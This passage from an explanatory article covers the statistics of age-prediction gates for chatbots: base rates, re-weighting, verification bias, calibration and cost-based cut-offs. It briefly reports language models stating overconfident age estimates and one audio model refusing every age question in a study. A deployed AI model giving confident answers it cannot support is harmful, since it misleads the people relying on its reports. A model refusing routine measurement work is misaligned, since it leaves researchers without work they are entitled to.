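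The base rate also depends on the country and the time of day. If teenagers and adults used the model at equal rates, the base rate would be 20% in a country with four adults per teenager and about 7% in a country with thirteen adults per teenager. Within a country, the proportion of users who are minors is likely to be higher after school than during school hours. A base rate averaged over all countries and hours could therefore be correct as an average but wrong for almost all of the gate's decisions.

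### Adjusting a score when the base rate changes

A calibrated score already has a base rate built into it. If 30% of the accounts scored 0.3 belong to minors, that holds only for a population like the one on which the company calibrated the classifier. The company doesn't have to retrain the classifier for each new population, however. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula for re-weighting the scores:

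minor weight = old score × (new base rate / old base rate)

adult weight = (1 − old score) × (new share of adults / old share of adults)

new score = minor weight / (minor weight + adult weight)

Suppose an account on the invented service, where the base rate is 10%, has a score of 0.30. Once 60% of minors give their true age, the base rate among declared adults is 4.3%. The minor weight is 0.30 × (0.043 / 0.10), or about 0.13, and the adult weight is 0.70 × (0.957 / 0.90), or about 0.74. The new score is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.74), or about 0.15. Counting accounts gives the same answer. Of every 100 accounts with that score, 30 belonged to minors and 70 to adults. Eighteen of the minors have now given their true age, so 12 of the remaining 82 account holders are minors, or about 15%.

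The correction is largest for a company that trained its classifier on equal numbers of minors and adults, which is a common way to include enough examples of the scarcer group. If minors hold 10% of a service's accounts, a score of 0.5 from such a classifier corresponds to a 10% probability that the user is a minor, so reading the score as a probability would overstate the chance fivefold.

When the new base rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the scores. They start with the old base rate, re-weight every score, take the average as the new base rate, and repeat until the estimate stops changing much. They tested this on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from two classes. When the true rate was 10%, their method estimated 14.7% on average, while the older method, which with two classes is the Rogan–Gladen correction, estimated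 18.1%. They had measured the network's error rates on its own training data, which usually makes a classifier look better than it is. That may explain part of the older method's error. Re-weighting with their method's estimate raised the share of correct classifications from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true rate.

All this depends on calibrated scores, which modern neural networks generally don't produce. They are often overconfident, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that the procedure competes well with newer methods that require retraining, provided the scores are calibrated first.

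Re-weighting also assumes that only the proportions of minors and adults have changed, and that each group behaves as it did in the old population. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) expresses this by splitting a score into the strength of the evidence, which stays fixed, and the base rate, which varies. Age prediction can break the assumption in at least two ways. A 15-year-old who lies about their birth date may write differently from one who doesn't. And ChatGPT's classifier already uses the time of day as a signal, so raising its scores again at four in the afternoon would count the hour twice.

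### When almost nobody has the attribute

Minors are common compared with users who intend serious misuse, such as breaking into a hospital's network or making a pathogen. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 intends such misuse, and a company has a test for it with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, much better than the invented age classifier. Among a million users, 100 intend misuse and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 who don't, so just under 1% of its flags are right. A flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 99, but it raises the chance that a user intends misuse only from 0.01% to about 1%.

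For half the flags to be right, the specificity would have to be about 99.99%. To measure that, the company would need to test tens of thousands of users it knew to be honest, and it would struggle to find enough known attackers to measure the sensitivity. The Rogan–Gladen correction wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the base rate either. If the company thought its specificity was 99.1% when it was really 99%, it would estimate 11 dangerous users in every 10,000 instead of 1. Security researchers and biologists would probably be falsely flagged most often, because their honest questions most resemble an attacker's.

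This helps explain why a company might grant access to its strongest cybersecurity and biology capabilities by application. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one underlying model that Anthropic released under two names on November 9, 2026. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in both fields. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic may have had other reasons for the split, but it can now decide who gets Mythos without first picking the few dangerous people out of all its users.

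The numbers are different when people have to apply, because far fewer are checked and they provide evidence, such as an employer and a purpose, that their conversations might not reveal. The share who mean harm could well be higher among applicants than among general users, since attackers want the less restricted version. Suppose 1,000 organizations apply and 10 of them mean harm, a rate a hundred times that of general users. A check with the same 99% sensitivity and specificity would flag about 10 dangerous applicants and 10 honest ones. Half the flags would be correct, and a person could investigate all 20.

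The drawback is that everyone who doesn't apply gets the safeguards, including nearly everyone who would have done no harm. Most of them will never ask for anything the safeguards block, but an independent security researcher may do so every day and may have nowhere to apply.

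## Measuring how often the classifier is wrong

A company needs its classifier's sensitivity and specificity to estimate the base rate and later to set the cut-off. It measures them by running the classifier on accounts whose holders' ages it already knows and counting the errors. It is hard to find test accounts that resemble those of real users, and to learn the ages of people who may not want to reveal them.

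### Which ages the test set contains

Almost any classifier can tell a 12-year-old from a 40-year-old, but telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old is much harder, since the two may be in the same classroom. A company can therefore change its classifier's measured accuracy just by changing whom it tests. Suppose the invented service's classifier is less accurate for older minors, and the company tries it on three test sets with different mixes of ages.

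| Age | Share flagged | Even mix | Mostly younger | Mostly older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 97% | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| 14 | 95% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 15 | 91% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| 16 | 85% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 17 | 72% | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| Measured sensitivity | | 88% | 93% | 82% |

The same thing happens with adults. Suppose that 30,000 of the service's 900,000 adults are 18, 150,000 are 19 to 24, and 720,000 are 25 or older. If the classifier flags 60%, 24% and 5% of these groups respectively, it wrongly restricts 90,000 adults, and its specificity is 90%. A test set with nobody under 25 would give a specificity of 95%, which would lead the company to expect only 45,000 wrongly restricted adults, half the actual number.

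Published results are consistent with this. *A-GE* (2026) describes an age check based on fine-grained motion. Its best accuracy was 93.8% with the age threshold at 16, 91.6% at 18 and 87.0% at 19. Each figure is the highest from several recording set-ups, so a typical result would be lower. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports error rates for the whole population, based on 283,515 test images, and notes that they would be higher among people near the age threshold.

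The remedy is to report the error rate for each year of age, along with the number of people tested, so that anyone can reweight the rates to match a particular service's users. The 12% miss rate that The Decoder relayed for OpenAI's classifier had no breakdown by age, so the classifier could be missing a few minors of every age or a large share of 17-year-olds.

### Guessing age from written conversation

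In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system could tell from conversation alone that a speaker was under 18. They generated 8,328 Chinese dialogues, about half from anonymized posts by people seeking help with personal problems and the rest from topics in school textbooks, adult courses and examinations. The test set contained 833 minors and 832 adults, none of whom stated their age or school stage. The system ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and was told to quote its evidence and check whom the evidence was about, so that a mother who mentioned her son's homework wouldn't be mistaken for a pupil.

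The system had a recall of 90.4% and a precision of 93.6%. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is another name for positive predictive value. The precision can't be carried over to a real service, because half the people in the test were minors. It can, however, be used to recover the specificity:

minors flagged = 0.904 × 833 ≈ 753

all flags = 753 / 0.936 ≈ 805

adults flagged = 805 − 753 = 52, or about 6.2% of the 832 adults

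On the invented service, where minors hold 10% of the accounts, the same system would flag 90,400 minors and about 55,800 adults, so its precision would fall from 93.6% to about 62%. A simpler version, which only asked the same model to judge the dialogue, had a precision of 83.2% in the test, and this would fall to about 35% at a base rate of 10%. A ten-point gap in precision on a balanced test set can therefore be much larger in practice.

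The dialogues could make the system look worse or better than it would be on real conversations. The researchers chose adults who are hard to classify, such as university students and people preparing for professional examinations, so the system might flag fewer ordinary adults as minors. But they also wrote every dialogue with a life stage in mind, and the system treats a speaker as an adult when it finds too little evidence. It could therefore miss more real minors, such as a 14-year-old who asks only for a pasta recipe. Zhang and colleagues did not report results by year of age, so the 80 or so minors the system missed could be mostly 17-year-olds.

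Even within their study, the results depended heavily on how hard the dialogues were. On the development dialogues, which stated the speaker's life stage outright, the final versions from two of the three runs flagged no adults by mistake. On 40 dialogues selected to include many hard cases, the three runs got 60%, 65% and 77.5% right. Fifty adults who read the same dialogues averaged 73%.

Real conversations appear to be harder still. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people stated who they were, and asked an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to place each person in one of four age brackets. It was right for 69% of those aged 18 to 24, 51% of those aged 25 to 34, 35% of those aged 35 to 44, and none of the 59 people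 aged 45 or over. It tended to guess that people interested in current technology were young. The study included no minors and used a fairly old model, and a company would have account data as well as text. Still, the results give little reason to expect 90% accuracy from ordinary chat.

For people whose age bracket it eventually got right, the model needed a median of 70% of their history to settle on the correct bracket. A classifier's sensitivity therefore depends on how long it has been receiving data about a user, so a company should measure sensitivity a day, a week and a month after sign-up.

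*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT failed to identify apparent teenagers within a week. Testers for Common Sense Media sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Later they wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT replied with remarks about being 13 but never moved the accounts to the teen version. The result is worrying, but it is weaker evidence than 1,000 prompts might suggest, because the classifier classifies accounts and Fowler doesn't say how many there were. The testers were also only posing as teenagers, so signals such as their hours of use may have matched an adult's.

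### Guessing age from speech

Young children often talk to a chatbot instead of typing. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, tested models from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia on recordings of 28 children aged 5 to 10 and 250 children aged about 8 to 11. They ran five studies that varied clip length, background noise, whether the child was reading or speaking freely, and whether the model received audio or a transcript. For each clip, they asked whether the speaker was over 13, whether they were over 18, and how old they were. They asked each question three times.

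From audio, the models wrongly judged children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of their usable answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview had both the lowest rate, on 30-second clips, and the highest, when the researchers cut the same clips to six seconds. Its error rate on whether the children were under 18, the question that matters for an under-18 gate, rose from 0.2% to 40%. These should have been easy cases, since every child was 11 or younger. For the longer clips, the models did worse with transcripts than with audio. Using transcripts alone, the Google and OpenAI models each judged the children to be over 13 in more than half their answers.

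Stewart and colleagues call these errors false positives, but in the terms used here they are missed minors. The study included no adults, so it can't measure specificity, and a model that answered "child" every time would have scored perfectly.

The researchers also found faults that produced no error message. A Google software library encoded each recording twice before sending it, so the model received unreadable data. The model still gave confident age estimates for 70 of 84 recordings and described the resonant voices of mature adults. Its estimates averaged 36.8 years, although the children in the recordings were 7.4 years old on average. The researchers had spent months looking for explanations in the recordings, adding noise to some and removing it from others. After they updated the library, the model's estimate for one 7-year-old went from 48 to 7.

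In May 2026, partway through the study, OpenAI replaced its model with gpt-audio. The new model refused to answer either yes-or-no question, each of which was asked 924 times, so a company that had validated its age check on the old model would have had to start again. In 264 of 8,340 pairs, a model's answers contradicted each other, classifying the speaker as over 18 but not over 13.

A measured error rate applies to a whole system on a particular date, including the software that carries data to the model. A company can catch many faults in the system by keeping a fixed set of accounts or recordings from people of known age and retesting the system on it after every update. It can also check a model's answers against each other. When Stewart and colleagues treated a speaker as over 13 only if the yes-or-no answer and the numerical estimate agreed, the error rate on audio fell below 3% in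 ten of twelve combinations of model and study. The rule would presumably restrict more adults, but the study couldn't measure how many.

### When the classifier gives no answer

The 42.5% error rate leaves out every attempt that produced no usable answer. The researchers made 750 attempts and got 259 answers, of which 110 put the child over 13. The other 491 were refusals, unclear replies and technical errors. If a product treated all 491 as children, the error rate would be 110 / 750, or 14.7%. If it treated them as adults, the rate would be 601 / 750, or 80.1%. Because gpt-audio gave no usable answers, its error rate would be 0% under the first rule and 100% under the second.

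Treating non-answers as children looks better here only because everyone in the study was a child. Suppose a classifier can't judge 20% of minors' accounts and 20% of adults' accounts, and has the usual 88% sensitivity and 90% specificity on the rest.

| How the gate treats accounts with no answer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out of the calculation | 88% | 90% |
| As minors | 90.4% | 72% |
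| As adults | 70.4% | 92% |

No real gate could work as the top row describes, because a service has to give every user some version of the model. A company should count non-answers the way its gate handles them and report how many there were. The same applies to a classifier that runs only in some conversations. Zhang and colleagues built a separate step to decide when to check whether a user is a minor, and it recognized 86% of the requests that called for a check. If that rate and the 90.4% sensitivity both held on a real service, and the errors were unrelated, the system would catch only about 78% of minors.

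### The minors nobody checks

On a live service, a company learns users' true ages largely from proof-of-age checks, and flagged users are the ones with a reason to take them. OpenAI leaves the option to verify out of the age settings for accounts it already treats as adult. It may test those accounts another way, but it will learn little from the checks about the minors it has missed.

Suppose the invented service checks all 178,000 flagged accounts and nobody else. It finds 88,000 minors and 90,000 adults, which gives a sound measurement of the classifier's positive predictive value. It finds none of the minors the classifier missed, because they are all among the accounts it didn't check, so its results would be the same whether there were 12,000 of them or 120,000.

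Medical researchers call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal for 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 are found to have cancer. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the same rates hold for patients who had no biopsy, about 67 of the 100 with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have cancer. The scan then detected only about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The same correction raises its specificity from 58% to 91%.

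The mistake is common even among specialists. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had verification bias.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the accounts that the classifier didn't flag. The invented service has 822,000 of them, including 12,000 missed minors, so a random 5,000 should contain about 73 minors. The company then scales up:

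missed minors = 822,000 × (73 / 5,000) ≈ 12,000

sensitivity = 88,000 / (88,000 + 12,000) = 88%

The sample has to be random. If the company checked only unflagged accounts that other users had reported as children, it would overestimate how many minors the classifier missed and so underestimate the classifier's sensitivity. It can sample more of the accounts that scored just below the cut-off, where most missed minors probably are, as long as it weights the results to match the number of accounts at each score.

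Getting people to take part is harder than drawing the sample. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 ignore the request, and 50 of the 73 minors are among them. The company finds 23 minors in 4,000 checks, estimates that it has missed about 4,700, and reports a sensitivity of 95%. If it counted everyone who ignored the request as a minor, it would estimate about 168,000 missed minors and a sensitivity of 34%. The true figures are somewhere in between, but the range is too wide to be useful. The company would do better to follow up with the people who didn't reply, perhaps offering to pay them, than to enlarge the sample.

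Errors in the age check matter more in this sample than among flagged accounts, because nearly everyone in the sample is an adult. If a selfie check mistook 1% of adults for minors, it would add about 49 false minors to the 73 real ones. A company would also distort its results if it demanded a passport from flagged users but accepted a typed birth date from everyone else. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, researchers who use a better reference test on people who tested positive than on those who tested negative will overestimate both sensitivity and specificity.

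The sampling would also require about 4,927 adults on the invented service, all of whom the classifier had judged correctly, to prove their age. Counting each check as one point, as in the cost ratio, gives a total of 4,927 points, which equals the harm of missing about 616 minors at a ratio of 8. That is reasonable for a yearly audit of a million accounts, but a small service might prefer to recruit paid volunteers and accept that they differ from its users.

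### How much a sample can prove

Another random sample of 5,000 would probably contain more or fewer than 73 minors. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The intervals below use Wilson's formula, which works better for rare events than adding and subtracting two standard errors. They assume that everyone sampled takes an accurate check and that the company has checked every flagged account.

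| Unflagged accounts checked | Minors found | Estimated missed minors, 95% interval | Sensitivity, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7 | 5,600 to 23,500 | 79% to 94% |
| 5,000 | 73 | 9,600 to 15,100 | 85% to 90% |
| 20,000 | 292 | 10,700 to 13,400 | 87% to 89% |

Reporting sensitivity by age widens the confidence intervals. If a company tests 1,000 known minors, spread evenly from 13 to 17, only 200 of them are 17. A measured sensitivity of 72% for that group would have an interval of about 65% to 78%. To narrow the interval to three points either way, the company would need to test about 860 people of that age.

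The sample size for judging a classifier's error rate should be the number of people tested rather than the number of answers. In one of Stewart and colleagues' studies, Google's model gave 751 usable answers, but they came from only 28 children, and answers about the same child's voice tend to be right or wrong together. The researchers were therefore right to calculate their intervals by resampling children. The small ranges that Zhang and colleagues give, such as 90.4% plus or minus 1.1 points, measure how much the result varied across three runs of the system on the same dialogues. With 833 minors in the test, the confidence interval for sensitivity is about 88% to 92%.

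A classifier can make no errors in a test and still have an error rate above zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a test with no errors, which is about 3 / n for small rates. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A company that tested 300 minors and missed none could still have a miss rate of 1%. To show with 95% confidence that it missed no more than 0.1% of the youngest children, New York's strictest limit, a company would need to test about 3,000 of them and miss none.

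The same rule applies to the sample of unflagged accounts. If the invented service checked only 50, it would have an almost even chance of finding no minors and might conclude that it had missed none. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study that reported 100% sensitivity for a cervical cancer test after correcting for verification bias. The study found no missed cases, but only 122 of its 435 participants received the definitive examination. One missed case would have cut the corrected sensitivity to 70%.

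Resampling doesn't give a useful interval when the sample contains no errors, because every resample will contain none either. In one condition, the two-answer rule that Stewart and colleagues tried let none of the 28 children pass as over 13, and they give an interval of 0.0% to 0.0%. By the exact version of the rule of three, up to about 10% of similar children could still pass.

### Testing whether a score is a probability

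Sensitivity and specificity describe a classifier at one cut-off. To choose a different cut-off, a company also needs to know whether the classifier's scores are calibrated. To test this, it groups accounts by score, checks the ages of a random sample from each group, and compares the average score with the share who are minors. In this invented example, it checks 1,000 accounts in each of four groups.

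| Average score | Minors found | Share who are minors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 4% |
| 0.30 | 210 | 21% |
| 0.60 | 430 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 700 | 70% |

The difference at the lowest score could be chance, but the others are too large for that. With 1,000 accounts, the interval around 21% runs from about 19% to 24%, well below 30%. The classifier is overconfident, and the company can correct it by replacing each score with the share of minors observed at that score. It should then repeat the test on new accounts, since a correction will always fit the data used to make it. The company can also use the checks to estimate sensitivity if it weights each group by its number of accounts.

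A classifier can rank accounts well without being calibrated. For example, halving every score from a calibrated classifier would make the probabilities wrong but leave the ranking unchanged. Zhang and colleagues report an average precision of 0.957, which measures only the ranking. A value of 1 would mean that every minor scored higher than every adult.

The risk is greatest when a company asks a language model how confident it is and uses the reply as a score. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written cautiously and formally, for a teacher, and DeepSeek V4 attributed that answer to an adult in 38 of 42 trials. DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o did about as well as guessing, or slightly worse, while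 reporting average confidence of 73% to 88%. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, reporting average confidence of 67% while being right 94% of the time.

Across the study's conditions, Claude Fable 5 was also the only model that was more confident when it was right, though the link was weak. Three of the others were more confident when they were wrong. The adults who read Zhang and colleagues' dialogues judged their own accuracy better. They were right 55% of the time when they reported the lowest confidence and 79% when they reported the highest. Lee used just three texts, chosen because their style was misleading, so the study can't show how often models fail in this way, but its results are a good reason to test a model's stated confidence before using it.

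### Minors who try to pass as adults

The 17-year-old in Lee's study wasn't trying to fool anyone. Some minors on a real service will be, because they want what the adult version offers, and the classifier will catch fewer of them. The service's overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the two rates:

sensitivity = (share who try × sensitivity for those who try) + (share who don't × sensitivity for those who don't)

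Suppose the classifier catches 88% of minors who behave as usual and 50% of those who try to pass as adults. If a quarter of minors try, its sensitivity is 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.88, or 78.5%. Out of 100,000 minors, the service would then miss 21,500, compared with 12,000 if none tried. If half tried, it would miss 31,000.

A test on volunteers will usually produce the 88%, since they have already given their real age and have no reason to hide it. Testers who pose as evasive teenagers can help a company estimate the 50%, but not the share of real users who behave that way. That share will also vary with what the adult version allows. The minors who try hardest to avoid detection may be the ones most interested in the riskiest features, in which case missing one of them does more harm than the average used in the cost ratio.

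A random check of unflagged accounts includes these minors even if the company doesn't know who they are. If a quarter of minors try to hide their age from the classifier, a sample of 5,000 should contain about 129 minors instead of 73. The gap between the sensitivity measured on volunteers and the sensitivity measured on the service roughly indicates how much evasion there is. This estimate will probably be too low, because a minor who hides their age is also likely to ignore a request to prove it.

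## Computing the cut-off

Once a company has a cost ratio and calibrated scores, it can find the cut-off by comparing two expected costs. Let p be the probability that an account belongs to a minor. Let C_M be the cost of missing a minor and C_A the cost of restricting an adult, so the cost ratio is C_M / C_A.

expected cost of restricting the account = (1 − p) × C_A

expected cost of leaving it alone = p × C_M

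Restricting is no more costly than leaving the account alone when (1 − p) × C_A ≤ p × C_M. Collecting the terms that contain p gives C_A ≤ p × (C_A + C_M), so the company should restrict when

p ≥ C_A / (C_A + C_M) = 1 / (1 + cost ratio)

At a ratio of 8, the cut-off is 1/9, or about 11%. An account at that cut-off has an 89% chance of belonging to an adult, and the company restricts it anyway. Similarly, Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

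Setting a cut-off by weighing costs is older than machine learning. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) takes its cost model from a 1922 article by Ångström on weather warnings, in which acting on a forecast has a small immediate cost and missing the event has a larger one later. Medicine uses a similar rule, in which a doctor treats once the probability of disease passes a threshold. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds, because a doctor can also order a test first, as a gate can ask for proof of age. Elkan worked out the two-way choice for classifiers and showed that the decision depends on the four possible costs (restricting or not restricting, for a minor or an adult) only through a single number, which stays the same if every cost is doubled.

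It is easy to be off by one when converting a cut-off to a ratio. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's cut-off is 10%, but the ratio is 9, not 10, because only nine of the ten biopsies are unnecessary.

The formula gives the cut-off as a probability, but a classifier's score may not match the actual probability that a user is a minor. In the calibration test described earlier, 21% of the accounts that scored 0.30 belonged to minors. A company with a ratio of 4 needs a cut-off of 20%, so with that classifier it should flag accounts that score just under 0.30 or higher.

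### When restriction becomes the default

The same rule can be written in terms of evidence. A probability of at least 1 / (1 + cost ratio) means odds of at least 1 / cost ratio. Since the odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the company should restrict when

likelihood ratio ≥ adults per minor / cost ratio

The invented service has nine adults for every minor. An account with no evidence either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a 10% chance of belonging to a minor. If the cost ratio is 9, that account is exactly at the cut-off. At any higher cost ratio, the company restricts people by default and uses the classifier to find evidence that someone is an adult. At a cost ratio of 20, the company restricts any account with a likelihood ratio of 0.45 or more, so a user avoids restricted mode only if their behavior is over 2.2 times as likely from an adult as from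 a minor.

This matters most for new accounts, about which the company knows almost nothing. With a ratio of 8, it would give them all the ordinary model, but with a ratio of 10 it would restrict them all. Few companies have data that could justify choosing 8 over 10 or the reverse, so they should deliberately decide how to treat new accounts instead of leaving it to how the ratio is rounded.

OpenAI has committed to defaulting to the under-18 version when in doubt. This implies that treating a minor as an adult is worse than treating an adult as a minor, by a factor greater than the number of adults per minor. If minors make up 8% to 15% of users, a plausible range for a general chatbot, that factor is at least 6 to 12. The share of minors is lower among users who have said they are adults, so the implied factor is higher for them.

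### Reading the cut-off from a curve

A company can also find the cut-off on a graph. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false-flag rate, which is 1 minus specificity. Each point on the curve is one possible cut-off. The cut-offs that require the strongest evidence are at the bottom left, where the classifier flags almost nobody, and the curve rises to the top right, where the classifier flags everybody.

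Lowering the cut-off slightly adds a thin slice of accounts to those flagged. The slope of the curve at that point is the share of all minors who fall in the slice divided by the share of all adults who do, which is the likelihood ratio of those accounts. The best cut-off is therefore where

slope = adults per minor / cost ratio

*Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* uses this rule, which it credits to Metz, to choose the liver stiffness at which treatment should start. The graph is useful when a classifier ranks accounts well but its scores aren't probabilities, because the curve depends only on the ranking.

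### Four ratios on the invented service

To see what the rule does, suppose the classifier's raw scores form a bell curve for adults and another of the same width for minors, with the minors' average 2.457 standard deviations higher. That gap reproduces the classifier used so far, which catches 88% of minors and leaves 90% of adults alone. With nine adults per minor, the best cut-off, measured in standard deviations above the adult average, is

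2.457 / 2 + ln(9 / cost ratio) / 2.457

| Cost ratio | Cut-off (probability) | ROC slope | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed minors | Wrongly restricted adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9 | 63% | 98% | 36,900 | 15,200 |
| 9 | 10% | 1 | 89% | 89% | 11,000 | 98,700 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.45 | 94% | 82% | 6,000 | 164,800 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.09 | 99% | 60% | 1,400 | 361,700 |

A company that raised its ratio from 20 to 100 would catch about 4,700 more minors and restrict 197,000 more adults, or 42 adults for each additional minor caught. The setting of 88% and 90% is best for a ratio of just under 8, which is also the ratio worked out earlier for the invented harms.

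With real scores, the lowest-cost cut-off can differ from the one the formula gives. *Label leakage unmasked* tried different cost ratios on a model that screens for autism and recorded which cut-off gave the lowest cost on its data. Ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10 led to cut-offs of 0.48, 0.34, 0.14 and 0.02. The formula gives 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.09, which agrees well except at the last ratio. At a ratio of 5 the model already detected 99.8% of cases, so the next cut-off depended on the few it still missed. A company that searches for the lowest-cost cut-off on a test sample should distrust the result at extreme ratios, because it too may depend on a few cases.

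### Rules that leave out the cost ratio

Many teams choose a cut-off without mentioning costs, but every cut-off implies a cost ratio. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* explains that ranking accounts by likelihood ratio is best whether the aim is to minimise errors, minimise cost or keep one type of error below a fixed limit. Teams therefore mostly agree about which accounts are more suspicious and differ only in where they set the cut-off.

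Maximizing accuracy implies a ratio of 1, which is defensible only where missing a minor is no worse than restricting an adult. On the invented service, that ratio would mean missing more than a third of the minors. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. A team that follows research habits may therefore adopt this ratio without noticing.

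Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and researchers who use it pick the cut-off where it is highest. Youden presented it as treating both errors as equally undesirable, but Smits (2010) showed in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that this is true only when half the population has the condition. The index peaks where the ROC slope is 1, so using that cut-off means treating a missed minor as worse than a misclassified adult by a factor equal to the number of adults per minor. That factor is 9 when 10% of users are minors and 49 when 2% are.

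Suppose the invented service starts asking for birth dates and 60% of minors answer truthfully. Among users who declare themselves adults, there are now 22.5 actual adults for each minor. A team using Youden's index would keep the same cut-off, and so would treat missing one minor as equivalent to wrongly restricting 22.5 adults, up from 9, although nobody has changed their mind about the harm. A team that kept its ratio at 9 would require stronger evidence before restricting a user. It would miss about 3,500 more of the remaining minors than the first team and restrict 49,500 fewer adults, or about 14 fewer for each additional minor missed.

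Smits still accepts the index in some cases. A high implied ratio is reasonable when a condition is rare and a positive result means only a visit to the doctor. The equivalent for a gate would be a service with few minors where a flag leads to at most a quick check.

Another common choice is the point where the two error rates are equal. On the bell curves above, this is the same cut-off as Youden's, with both rates at 11%, but only because the curves are equally wide. If minors' scores were 1.5 times as spread out, the equal-error cut-off would miss 16% of minors and restrict 16% of adults, while the cut-off that maximizes Youden's index would miss 20% of minors and restrict 11% of adults. The equal error rate is useful for comparing two classifiers with a single number. There is little reason to use it to set the cut-off for a gate, because equal rates don't mean equal numbers of people,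 let alone equal amounts of harm.

### A ceiling on missed minors

Companies and regulators that would rather not put a number on harm to a child can instead fix the largest share of minors they are willing to miss, then restrict as few adults as that limit allows. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after the two statisticians who developed the same idea for hypothesis testing. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) lists it as one of a classifier's three main aims, alongside making the fewest errors and incurring the lowest cost. The case for it is strongest when costs are hard to measure, such as the anxiety and pain that follow from mistakes in disease screening, an example Huang (2026) gives in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*.

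With a ceiling of 5% on missed minors, the invented service would restrict about 187,500 adults. The slope of the ROC curve at that point is 0.36, so choosing this ceiling implies that missing a minor is 9 / 0.36, or 25, times as bad as restricting an adult.

A classifier can meet an error cap on a test sample and still exceed it on the whole population. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and, for each one, set the cut-off so that the error in the sample just met a 5% cap. About half the resulting classifiers exceeded the cap on the population, because a sample is about as likely to understate a classifier's error as to overstate it.

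Their remedy is to leave a margin that depends on the size of the sample. To be 95% confident of missing no more than 5% of minors, a company needs at least 59 known minors whose data wasn't used to train the classifier, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. With only 59, it has to set the cut-off low enough to catch every one. With 1,000, it can miss 38, where the simple method would allow 50. On the invented service, aiming for 3.8% instead of 5% would restrict about 35,000 more adults. Testing more minors would reduce that number.

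Huang found that sensitivity also falls short when a company uses the same data to fit the classifier and to set its cut-off. In simulations with a target of 95%, average sensitivity on new cases was below the target because the classifier had been fitted partly to chance patterns in the data. Huang corrects for this by repeatedly splitting the data in half and measuring how far the cut-off shifts between the half used for fitting and the half held back. The correction can aim to meet the target on average or with high probability. A company facing an annual test with legal consequences needs high probability, while one setting an internal goal may need only the average.

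Wrong ages in the test sample have the opposite effect. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) describes earlier work showing that mislabeled examples make the method of Tong and colleagues too cautious. Suppose 3% of the "minors" in the sample are really adults, perhaps parents using a child's account. The classifier labels most of them adults, which counts as misses, so the company lowers the cut-off to compensate. It would then miss 2.9% of real minors instead of 5% and restrict about 69,000 more adults than necessary.

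### New York's ceilings, and who pays for them

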